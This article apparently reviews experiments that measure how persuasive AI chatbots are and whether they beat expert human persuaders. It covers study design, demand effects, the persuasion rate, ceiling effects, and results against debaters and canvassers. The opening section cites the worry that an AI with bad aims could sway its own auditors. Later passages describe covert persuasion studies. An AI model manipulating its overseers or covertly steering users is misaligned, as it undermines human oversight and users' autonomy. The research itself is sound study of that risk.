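# Can experiments on people measure AI persuasion beyond the human level?

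## How do experiments measure an AI's power to persuade?

In AI persuasion experiments, volunteers talk with an AI that tries to change their minds, and researchers record how far their opinions or actions shift. The AI is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the conversation is usually typed. University groups, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and developers such as Google DeepMind run these experiments. Part of the interest is political, because campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also cites a safety concern as one of its motivations, that an AI with bad aims could sway the people whose job is to audit it.

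In October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it had superhuman general intelligence (post reproduced in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). Three years later, experimenters report that AI beats expert human persuaders in text chat. How much such a result shows depends on how the experiments work and on a few definitions.

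### What counts as persuasion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines persuasion broadly as any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. This includes rational persuasion, which uses facts, reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject. It also includes manipulation, which bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, the deliberate creation of false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. Coercion, which forcibly removes options, is not persuasion. The economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, similarly count only messages and exclude payment and force.

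Most experiments don't distinguish between kinds of persuasion. If a participant's opinion moves from 40 to 55 on a scale, the measured change is the same whether the persuader gave a sound argument or invented a statistic. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" and count manipulative tactics in the transcripts separately.

Superhuman persuasion means persuading better than the best humans under the same conditions. Any claim of it needs to specify which humans the AI was compared with and under what conditions. An AI that is more persuasive than randomly chosen crowd workers may still be less persuasive than champion debaters. Even if it beats the debaters in typed chat, it may lose to them in person.

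### One experiment, step by step

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues follow the standard design. The researchers recruited persuadees through Prolific, an online marketplace for paid research participants, and paid them about £12 an hour. All were adults fluent in English, and a short screening task removed people who were not engaging with the study. Each persuadee received one of ten statements about British policy and rated it on three scales from 0 to 100. The mean of the three ratings is the persuadee's starting attitude.

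Software then randomly assigned each persuadee to an AI model, a human persuader who was logged in at the time, or a control group. Nobody told the persuadees whether their partner was an AI or a human. The chat ran for two to ten turns, and the persuadee could end it after the second. Each turn consisted of one message from the persuadee and one reply. The median conversation that aimed to persuade took 14 minutes. Afterwards the persuadee rated the same three items again.

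Randomly assigning people to groups lets an experiment measure cause and effect, unlike a survey. With enough people, the groups start out alike in politics, stubbornness and everything else, so a difference at the end must come from the conversation or from chance.

The control group needs a conversation too, which researchers call an active control. In the 2026 experiments, it was a chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how chatbots shift users' views, had control participants talk about travel because half of its topics concerned relations between people and chatbots, and merely talking to a chatbot might change people's views on those topics. An active control subtracts any such effect. Akbulut and colleagues instead had control participants read information cards that favoured one side, so their effects show what a conversation adds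 to one-sided reading. A 5-point effect compared with reading those cards is a different quantity from a 5-point effect compared with a chat about travel, so it would be a mistake to rank two models by comparing the two.

Suppose both groups begin with an average of 50, and after the chats the control group averages 52 and the AI group 64. The AI group rose by 14 points, but it would have risen by 2 anyway, from second thoughts or from answering the question twice. The persuasive effect is the difference between the final averages, 64 − 52 = 12 percentage points (pp). One percentage point is one step on the 0 to 100 scale. Studies with other scales often divide this difference by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of answers in a group. If answers here had an SD of 30, the effect would be 12/30, or 0.4 SD.

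Published figures come from a regression, which makes the same comparison with less noise. Hackenburg and colleagues predict each final attitude from the starting attitude, the issue, the group and the number of earlier conversations the persuadee has had, and they allow for consistent differences between individual persuaders and between individual persuadees. Much of the noise reduction comes from including the starting attitude. With an SD of 30 and 1,000 people in each group, a plain difference of means has a standard error of about 1.3 pp. If starting attitudes account for three quarters of the variation in final ones, the standard error drops to about 0.7 pp, which matters when the gap between two good persuaders is only a few points.

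If people who dislike the AI's arguments leave before the second rating, those who stay will look more persuaded than the whole group was. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, with 76,977 participants. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of people left before the second rating. The researchers reran the analysis assuming that none of these people had changed their views, and the main results held.

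An average effect of 12 pp could mean that everyone moved 12 points, that a fifth of the people moved 60 points and the rest didn't move, or that some people moved away from the persuader's position while others moved far enough toward it to make up for them. The effect also depends on where people start. In the most persuasive conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025, it was 15.9 pp across all participants but 26.5 pp among those who initially disagreed. A 12 pp effect also doesn't mean that 12% of people changed sides, because a person who moves from 45 to 57 crosses the midpoint, while one who moves from 70 to 82 already supported the policy.

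Some experimenters record actions as well as opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the AI tried to get people to sign real British petitions, while control participants chatted about subjects such as recycling or antibiotics. Signing is a yes-or-no outcome, and an older measure exists for such outcomes.

### The persuasion rate

DellaVigna and Gentzkow wanted to compare advertisements, canvassing, fundraising letters and news broadcasts, which reach different shares of their audiences and start from different levels of support. They used the persuasion rate, the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and were not already persuaded:

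f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

Here yT is the share of the treatment group that takes the action, and yC is the share of the control group that does. The shares of those groups that received the message are eT and eC, and y0 is the share that would have taken the action without the message. Researchers seldom observe y0 and usually use yC instead, which is reasonable when hardly anyone in the control group received the message or when the effect is small.

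Suppose 40% of a control group and 52% of a treated group support a measure, and that everyone in the treated group, but nobody in the control group, got the message. Then f = 100 × (0.52 − 0.40)/(1 − 0) × 1/(1 − 0.40) = 20%. Out of every hundred people, 60 would not have supported the measure without the message, and the message persuaded 12 of them.

The formula follows from assuming that each unpersuaded person who receives the message converts with probability f, written as a fraction. The share of group i taking the action is then y0 + ei × f × (1 − y0). Subtracting the control group's share from the treatment group's cancels the first term, and dividing by the exposure gap and by 1 − y0 leaves f.

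Both corrections can be large. In an experiment in Chicago in 1924, a card reminding people to register to vote raised registration from 33% to 42%. Since 67% would not have registered without the card, the persuasion rate is 9/67, or 13.4%. DellaVigna and Gentzkow also imagine mailers that raise turnout by one percentage point. If only 10% of the group received a mailer and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

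They warn that the rate is an average that varies with the message, the sender and the audience. When nobody knows how many people saw a message, they assume that everyone did, which makes the result a lower bound. A later analysis, *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, defines the causal rate as the probability that someone acts with the message, given that they would not have acted without it, and shows that the usual formula often overstates that probability. No experiment observes the same person both with and without the message, so any figure for "people converted" depends on assumptions that a simple difference of averages does not need.

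### The participant as instrument

When researchers test whether an AI can write software, a program runs the AI's code against prepared cases and marks each one right or wrong. The marks don't depend on anyone's reaction, and researchers can write harder cases once models pass them all. Persuasion has no equivalent set of correct answers. Akbulut and colleagues argue that an attempt at manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their view, so a test that scores only the AI's text leaves out the person's response. Simulated users don't solve this problem, because the results are only as good as the simulation.

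The volunteers a persuader tries to sway also provide the measurement, through their answers. The score therefore reflects the persuader's skill and anything else that affects those answers, such as boredom, a misread slider or a wish to get on with the next paid task.

The oldest worry of this kind is about demand effects. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) describes these as occurring when participants distort their behaviour in a misguided attempt to please the experimenter by confirming the hypothesis. The psychologist Martin Orne raised the problem in 1962. Persuasion studies seem vulnerable to it because a participant who gives an opinion, hears twenty arguments on one side and is then asked the same question again can easily guess what the researchers hope to find.

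Researchers usually find out how much this problem matters by creating it on purpose. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published designs with more than 12,000 respondents and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. On average, the results did not change. A cash reward for answers that fitted the hypothesis produced a detectable shift in some of the experiments, but not in the pooled data. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports a similar result from 2,254 participants.

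Other work does find an effect of experimenter demand, mostly a modest one. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, pushed participants in both directions across 11 classic tasks and found bounds averaging 0.13 SD. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, told people they would be doing the researchers a favour by choosing higher or lower than they normally would. Even this could not erase or reverse a real effect, though in the larger online samples it could produce an apparent effect where the true effect was zero. The most worrying evidence comes from *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, which covers 252 results from 52 studies. The average shift toward the hypothesis was 0.21 on a scale comparable to standard deviations, but the range to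 expect in a new study ran from −0.46 to 0.89, and some participants apparently do the opposite of what they think the researcher wants.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single open conversation with a persuasive chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.36 SD. A demand effect of 0.13 SD would account for about a third of that shift, and the 0.13 figure comes from studies that induced demand deliberately. Ordinary politeness therefore probably doesn't explain the whole shift, though it could well inflate it.

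Persuasion experiments also offer some evidence about demand effects, in which participants change their answers to please the researcher. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested, with 1,500 participants, what happens when researchers disclose that a chatbot intends to persuade. If participants were eager to please, the disclosure should have made them change their views more, but they changed them less. This does not rule out demand effects, since a warning also gives people a reason to resist, and that resistance may have been stronger than the wish to please. Hackenburg and colleagues instead point out that part of their AI effect remained five to ten months later, when the wish to please a researcher should have worn off. That argument covers only the part that lasted, which was small.

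Researchers can limit demand effects in several ordinary ways. Each participant sees only one condition, so they can't see the comparison being tested. Everything happens on a screen, with no experimenter present to show approval. In the petition study, the instructions told the AI not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. When the outcome is a real signature or donation, participants must do more than voice agreement to please the researchers. An active control, such as a chat about recycling, helps less because it gives no hint of which answer on rail fares is wanted. Comparing AI with human persuaders is safer. Participants in both groups hear a case for the same side without being told who is making it, so much of any demand effect should cancel when researchers subtract one group's result from the other's. De Quidt and his co-authors conclude that good design is normally enough and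 that the likely impact is limited. That seems right for effects of several points, but less so for effects near zero.

### Detecting and bounding

Two questions about these experiments need different kinds of evidence. The detection question is whether a test can show persuasive ability above the human level. The bounding question is whether a low score can show that an AI lacks that ability.

Detecting persuasion beyond the human level is simple in principle. Researchers give the AI and the best human persuaders they can find the same audience, issues and time, and compare how far each moves opinions. One sound result in the AI's favour is enough to show that it is more persuasive than those humans under those conditions, however badly it might do elsewhere.

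A low score is much harder to interpret than a high one, because it could have causes other than weak ability. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, scores depended heavily on how much effort went into drawing the ability out. Telling the model to be as persuasive as possible produced an average effect of 8.3 pp, while telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.6 pp. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from roughly 6 pp to 9 pp when the researchers added a second model to pick the most promising of a dozen or more candidate replies. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size but different in their later training, scored 8.6 and 11.8 pp. Researchers who had measured only the lower figure in each pair would have underestimated what the system could do, and could not have known this from the score alone.

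A measured effect is a lower bound on an AI's power to persuade. After allowing for chance and for demand effects, where participants give the answers they think researchers want, it shows that the AI can shift opinion at least this far with these people, in this much time, under these instructions. A better prompt or a longer conversation might shift it further. To treat the effect as an upper bound, researchers would have to show that no better method exists, but an experiment can only test the methods its designers thought of and were allowed to use.

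The words "with these people, in this much time" also limit the claim in the other direction, because an AI may have less influence outside the experiment. The stealth study gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use and, for eight weeks, had it covertly argue against the position on universal basic income that some of them held. Attitudes moved by 0.034 SD, about a tenth of what one open conversation achieved, largely because the subject so rarely came up that exposure, as used in the persuasion rate, was close to zero. Tadepalli makes the general point that volunteers agree to give their attention when they sign up, while a canvasser or a campaign has to get it first. A large effect in the laboratory therefore sets a minimum for the AI's ability to persuade in a conversation that somebody has agreed to have, but not for its influence on an electorate.

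Experiments may not reveal the upper limit of an AI's power to persuade, because a stronger persuader might achieve more under conditions that the standard test doesn't include. An answer scale stops at 100, and people may stop changing their answers well before that, so two persuaders of unequal ability can get the same score. A 14-minute chat doesn't show what an AI could do with someone who talks to it every day for months. Research ethics forbid doing real harm to volunteers, which rules out some of the methods an unscrupulous persuader might use. People also don't reliably notice when someone is manipulating them, so asking them afterwards cannot make up for what the scores miss.

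## Have experiments found AI that persuades better than expert humans?

Experiments up to early 2025 found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and human persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour (Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so it was not statistically significant.

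That average combines very different comparisons. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude Sonnet 3.7, and in seven of the twelve comparisons people read one fixed message, so neither side could answer an objection. In two comparisons, people were asked only how effective a message seemed, and a message can seem effective without changing anyone's mind. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the variation in results came from real differences between the studies. When they put model, topic and format into one regression, AI did better against humans in conversations than in single messages, by 0.49 SD. This is weak evidence at most, because the regression fits six coefficients to twelve results and also ranks GPT-3 above GPT-4.

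### Paid rivals and campaign advertisements

In one of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people earned money for correct answers on a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. A persuader chatted with the quiz taker about each question and argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. Human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz taker chose that answer.

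Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it and 59.9% of the time when a human did. The figures were 88.6% and 85.1% for correct answers, and 45.7% and 35.4% for wrong ones. Claude's lead may have been smaller for correct answers because people already knew most of them. People who took the quiz alone scored 70.2%. Claude raised that to 82.4% when it argued for correct answers and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for wrong ones, and both changes were bigger than those humans made.

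This advantage had limits. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did better than humans only when it argued for wrong answers, and the human results in that comparison came from the earlier experiment. Claude's lead was about 13 percentage points at the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question. After quiz takers firmly rejected a false argument from Claude, their later compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%, while human persuaders saw no such drop. The human persuaders were also modest competition, since they were crowd workers who wrote about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70.

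Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared four AI models with a human benchmark, a campaign-style video in which a person argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with an AI raised it by 20.3. All four models beat the video. On a second issue, the minimum wage, a fault left the human video blank, so the researchers used an estimate from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the samples. The AI effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for the human benchmark.

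The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the median conversation had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot. The result can help a campaign choose between advertisements and chatbots, but it doesn't show that AI argues better than a person would in the same conversation, because the two groups received very different amounts of argument.

### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

For their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues looked for stronger human opponents and gave most of them time to prepare. They ran four studies between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. Three measured attitudes to British policies, and the fourth measured donations. They used six AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the attitude studies, they told every model to lead with information, the strategy that had worked best in their 2025 experiments.

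The table shows who the human persuaders were, how far they moved opinion compared with the control conversation, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
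| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation, same prizes | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, about £10 per conversation, same prizes | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, same prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

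The tournament winners came from a separate contest in which 1,154 crowd workers held 9,475 conversations over four elimination rounds. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also voted on which issues to argue, and every other group had to argue the same ones. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

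The debaters' and tournament winners' pay per conversation depended on how well they did relative to the AI, so lack of effort seems an unlikely explanation for their losses. Human persuaders also showed no sign of tiring over successive conversations.

After the debaters lost, 43 of them returned to train against the AI that had beaten them. A coaching tool let them practise with it, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the persuadee. They could also look up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Their effect rose by 1.0 pp, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have done nothing. Measured against the AI results from the same study each time, the gap went from 6.0 to 4.1 pp. (The 4.6 in the table compares the debaters with AI results pooled across all three attitude studies.)

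AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points, though its lead was smaller among people who already agreed with the position. In the first two studies, fewer people dropped out of conversations with AI than with humans, which could have distorted the comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues checked this with Lee bounds, which trim the group with fewer dropouts under the best and worst assumptions about who the extra people who stayed were. AI still led under the worst assumptions.

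In the donation study, each person being persuaded received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after the conversation. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain what a donation would concretely achieve. It competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm whose team had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The latest version of the paper reports a gain for AI of 14.7 percentage points (pp) of the bonus, or about 15 pence per person. In the June 2026 version, AI raised donations by 17.2 pp over the control group and the canvassers raised them by 6.4 pp, a lead of 10.8 pp for AI. Because the estimates differ between versions, the size of the result seems less certain than its direction.

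Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about ordinary giving. The firm's records support the objection, since its Save the Children donors gave about £36 on average. Persuadees in the experiment gave at most £1, from money they had just received. The study does show that AI's advantage extends beyond what people report on a slider to what they give, but it doesn't show whether AI would also raise more than a canvasser when donors are giving about £36 of their own money.

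### Why AI won

Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Over six replies, roughly the median length of a conversation, a debater would write about 320 words and an AI about 1,760.

To find out whether this difference in throughput mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down for a randomly chosen group of persuadees. Software held back each reply for about 92 seconds, and the instructions asked for replies of the debaters' length. Since models follow word limits only loosely, the researchers reset the requested length each day with the formula

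ℓ = (E − pM)/(1 − p)

where E is the average length they wanted, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned sample already collected. Suppose the aim is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the sample. The next request is for (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6 = 45 words, which brings the final average back to 51 if the model complies. In practice the replies averaged about 55 words.

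The restrictions reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 pp and eliminated its lead over the coached debaters (difference 0.0 pp, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Because the researchers assigned persuadees to the slower AI at random, this is good evidence that length and speed together caused the lead, but it doesn't show how much each contributed. Persuadees may also have lost interest while waiting a minute and a half for each short reply, and they did enjoy these conversations less.

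Hackenburg and colleagues propose a more specific explanation, that AI persuades better because it presents more facts. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders. Persuadees' ratings also fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each, and their ratings of feeling understood by about 7.

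This evidence for the role of facts is weaker than the evidence for the role of throughput, because nobody randomly assigned the number of claims while holding everything else constant. Conversations with more claims also contain more words, more lines of argument and more answers to objections, and any of these could explain the persuasion. The 89% figure also comes from a handful of group averages, which usually correlate much more strongly than individual conversations do.

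The debaters' results are hard to explain by the number of claims they made. Coaching raised that number by 54%, or 1.6 per conversation, which implies an increase from about 3 to 4.6. This brought no clear gain in persuasion, yet the debaters tied with a slowed AI that made about 12 claims. Going from 37 claims to 12 reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 percentage points, or about 2.6 points for each halving. If the same rule applied to humans, debaters with 4.6 claims should have done about 3.6 points worse than the slowed AI. They didn't, so something besides the number of claims must have helped them persuade people.

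Two other experiments also suggest that the number of facts doesn't fully explain AI's lead. Chen and colleagues used the same information-heavy instructions as the 2025 experiments and found no overall benefit. Three of their four models did slightly better with them, but GPT-4.1's effect dropped from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. In the quiz, Liu and colleagues found no clear link between the amount Claude wrote and its lead once they adjusted for other features of its language. The only feature they could tie to the lead was Claude's greater use of words such as "completely" and "absolutely", which accounted for about 1.4 points. They treat that finding as exploratory, and confidence may be more persuasive on a quiz question with two possible answers than in a debate about pensions. The evidence strongly supports throughput as a cause of AI's lead over the debaters, but the role of facts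 within it is plausible but unproven.

### How far above the human range?

A group average could hide a few people who persuade better than AI, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in the first two studies, counting coached debaters once before coaching and once after. The highest of the 318 estimates, for a coached debater, was 9.9 percentage points, below AI's average of 13.9.

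These individual figures are less certain than the group averages. A random layperson held about eight conversations and an elite debater about 18 before coaching. If the results of single conversations vary with an SD of 20 pp, an average over 18 of them has a standard error of about 4.7 pp, as large as AI's lead. The researchers therefore pull each individual estimate toward the average for that person's group, which removes much of the noise but would also make a true outlier look more ordinary. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI's average, and the researchers point out that chance alone would produce about 16. But that number assumes that every human is exactly as persuasive as AI. If most are several points worse, chance would produce fewer than 16. So the data contain no good evidence that any human beats AI, but if only one or two people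 did, the data couldn't reliably identify them.

The range of human ability appears to be narrow. The researchers estimated that true ability within a group varies with an SD of about 0.7 pp. (Their model found no spread at all among the elite debaters, so they used the figure from the groups combined.) AI's lead over the average elite debater is 5.6 points on a 100-point opinion scale, which on that estimate is about eight SDs because the human range is so narrow.

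The groups' effects are also close together. A random crowd worker with no preparation produced an effect of 4.7 pp, nearly half that of an elite debater who had weeks of notice, about 16 hours of paid research and coaching. In chess, a random volunteer would almost never win or draw against a grandmaster. Either people differ little in how well they persuade or, more plausibly, a short typed chat with a stranger gives them little opportunity to show how they differ. Nobody types very fast, and the conversation ends after ten turns at most.

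If people differ little in how persuasive they are, AI can outperform the best of them without being hugely persuasive, just as a car going 50 kilometres an hour is faster than any sprinter but slow for a car. AI's rank among humans is therefore a poor measure of how persuasive it is. Its lead in percentage points is more informative, but that also depends on how far participants' answers can move in the test.

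### Who and what the comparison left out

Some rules of the chat limited how fast the human persuaders could write, and speed seems to explain AI's lead. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could submit AI-written text, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for the other person's reply. A debater with eight hours of research had to write every message from scratch, whereas a campaign worker texting voters could paste in a prepared paragraph. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may have slowed the humans down. Letting debaters paste material they had prepared, or having several of them answer from one account, would show how much of the gap comes from skill and how much from typing speed.

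The debaters had also had less practice at this task than the AI. The AI's instructions came from experiments that compared eight strategies on tens of thousands of people. Before the coaching stage, each debater had held about five practice conversations, and nobody had told them how persuasive they had been. The coaching gave them that feedback and they improved little, so the imbalance probably explains only a small part of the gap. Still, eight hours is a short time to change a way of arguing they had developed over nearly nine years of competition.

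Having to write may have put some of the humans at a disadvantage. The canvassers did slightly worse than the tournament winners, which is surprising for people who persuade strangers for a living, unless much of their skill lies in speaking face to face. Earlier research gives some reason to doubt that a richer medium would change the outcome. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which political video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which skilled, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. We can't tell from either result how a canvasser would do against AI in person.

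The biggest omission is people whose methods need time and trust. A recruiter for a closed religious group may spend months befriending someone before asking for any commitment. A confidence trickster picks a promising victim, learns what that person wants and abandons those who seem suspicious. Random assignment prevents persuaders from choosing their targets, and a limit of ten turns leaves little time to befriend people or learn what they want. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they spoke to, so the results may not carry over to a relative, doctor or priest whom the listener already trusts. No salespeople, negotiators or politicians were tested either.

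Commentators disagree about how well AI persuades compared with humans. Tadepalli reads the results as showing that the best AIs now out-persuade the best humans anyone can find. Linch, who also counts relationship-building, mass persuasion and the invention of new ideologies as persuasion, places current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional. They are largely answering different questions. Tadepalli's description is roughly right for typed policy arguments, if "the best humans" means the best debaters and canvassers the researchers could recruit. Linch's ranking also covers abilities that few experiments have tested, so it rests mostly on an overall impression of how little influence AI seems to have had in the world.

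If AI has little influence outside experiments, that may only be because it is hard to get people's attention, which Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, considers harder than persuading them. In the American midterm elections of 2026, according to Tadepalli, one campaign got replies from only 1.7% of the voters its chatbots texted. If AI moved each person who replied 5 percentage points further than a human texter would have, the average gain over everyone texted would be less than 0.1 percentage points. Human texters also struggle to get replies, so the low response rate doesn't show that AI argues badly.

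In short typed conversations with paid volunteers, AI has so far moved opinions about 4 to 6 percentage points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. It outperformed the debaters because it wrote more and faster, and at human length and speed it was about as persuasive as they were. These results show that experiments can detect persuasion above the human level in this kind of conversation. They don't establish that AI would beat a human who had months to win someone's trust, or that its ability is far beyond the human range.

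## When stronger models score no higher, has persuasion levelled off or has the test?

A persuadee who already rates a policy at 95 out of 100 can move at most five points toward it, however good the persuader is. If enough persuadees start that close to the end of the scale, the test reaches a measurement ceiling, a point past which greater persuasive ability no longer produces a higher score. A new model that scores the same as an old one may then be a much better persuader. Current AI hasn't pushed most persuadees near the end of the scale, so the scale alone doesn't explain the flat results researchers have found so far. Short tasks and the time people need to read are more likely causes.

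### Room on the answer scale

The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is a simple way to model a bounded scale. It rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. Suppose a persuadee's answer is 100 × σ(z), where z is an underlying leaning with no upper or lower limit, and a persuader of strength d adds d to z. Someone who starts at 20 has z = ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. A persuader of strength 1 raises z to −0.39, which gives an answer of about 40, a shift of 20 points. The table shows the shift in points for three starting answers and four strengths.

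| Starting answer | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 4 | d = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 23 | 69 | 94 |
| 20 | 20 | 45 | 73 | 80 |
| 80 | 12 | 17 | 19.5 | 20 |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured d for a real persuader, and real answers may follow a different curve, but any scale with an end has a similar problem. If persuadees start at 80, a persuader of strength 8 beats one of strength 4 by half a point, which an ordinary experiment couldn't detect. If they start at 20, the gap is about 7 points.

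Today's average effects are still on the steep part of this curve. In the first two of their 2026 studies, Hackenburg and colleagues measured an effect of 13.9 pp for AI. For someone who starts at 50, a shift of that size takes a strength of about 0.6. Doubling the strength to 1.2 would raise the shift from about 15 points to 27, so the test would still show most of the improvement. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the average attitude rose from 50 before the chat to 61 after it, still 39 points below the top of the scale. The SD of the answers also grew slightly, from 25.7 to 27.1, whereas it would have shrunk if most people had reached the top.

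In their 2025 conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training raised the effect, compared with the average condition, by 69% among all participants and by 74% among those who initially disagreed. Those who disagreed had more room to move, so the two percentages should have been further apart if the top of the scale had been limiting the overall score much.

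Lack of room for change matters more for people who already agree. In the 2026 studies, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 pp among persuadees at the 25th percentile of prior agreement and 3.7 pp at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that less room for change may be part of the reason, and the logistic curve gives a rough idea of how large a part. Strengths of 0.6 and 0.35 produce shifts of about 15 and 9 points from a start of 50, close to what AI and the elite debaters achieved. They give the stronger persuader a lead of 6.0 points among people who start at 30 and 4.2 among people who start at 70. The lead measured in the studies fell more steeply, which may be partly because people who already agree have probably heard some of the arguments before. AI's lead was also smaller among persuadees who knew more about the issue (5.4 pp, compared with 7.0 pp among those who knew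 less).

Two tests of the same models can therefore find different gaps because one recruited more people who agreed at the start. The usable scale may also be shorter than it looks. Someone who is persuaded but keeps a few doubts might answer 80 and never go higher. If nobody went above 80, the average room for movement from a start of 50 would be 30 points, and AI would already have moved people almost half that far.

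### How fast persuadees can read

In the median conversation in the 2026 studies, the AI's replies totalled about 1,760 words. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and put the average silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, with most adults between 175 and 300. At the average speed, the AI's replies take about seven and a half minutes to read, and most adults would need between six and ten. The median chat lasted 14 minutes, during which the persuadee also had to think and type six messages. A debater's six replies total about 320 words, which take less than a minute and a half to read at the average speed.

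Typing speed limits the human persuaders, while the persuadee's reading speed limits AI. AI already writes a reply in under a second, so a model that wrote ten times faster would gain nothing. If a model wrote twice as much, the persuadee would need nearly 15 minutes to read it, which is longer than the whole median chat.

People can't easily read faster to keep up. Brysbaert finds no evidence that readers can choose among several speeds, beyond either reading a text or scanning it, and cites earlier work showing that nobody can read 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. Readers may even slow down when the content matters. Carver, whose work Brysbaert reviews, put the speed of reading to learn at about 200 words a minute. Some persuadees presumably skim long replies, in which case part of what AI writes already has no effect on them.

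How much this will hold back future models depends on how they persuade. If persuasion comes mostly from the amount of information, as the link between fact-checkable claims and persuasive effects suggests, AI already writes at least about half as much as people can read in a 14-minute chat. But AI made only about one claim every 48 words, so a terser writer could fit more claims into the same reading time.

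An AI that was better at choosing arguments could persuade more without making more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that making many claims may work because it raises the chance that the persuadee meets the argument they are most receptive to. If that is the reason, an AI that knew in advance which argument would work could be as persuasive in 50 words as current models are in 1,760. Models don't seem to be close to this. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the persuadee's initial rating and written reasons for it, and trained others on conversations labelled with nine further facts, such as age and party. This personalisation added only 0.43 pp (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). For now, models persuade by making many claims, and a short chat leaves limited room to make more.

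### What happens to scores as models grow

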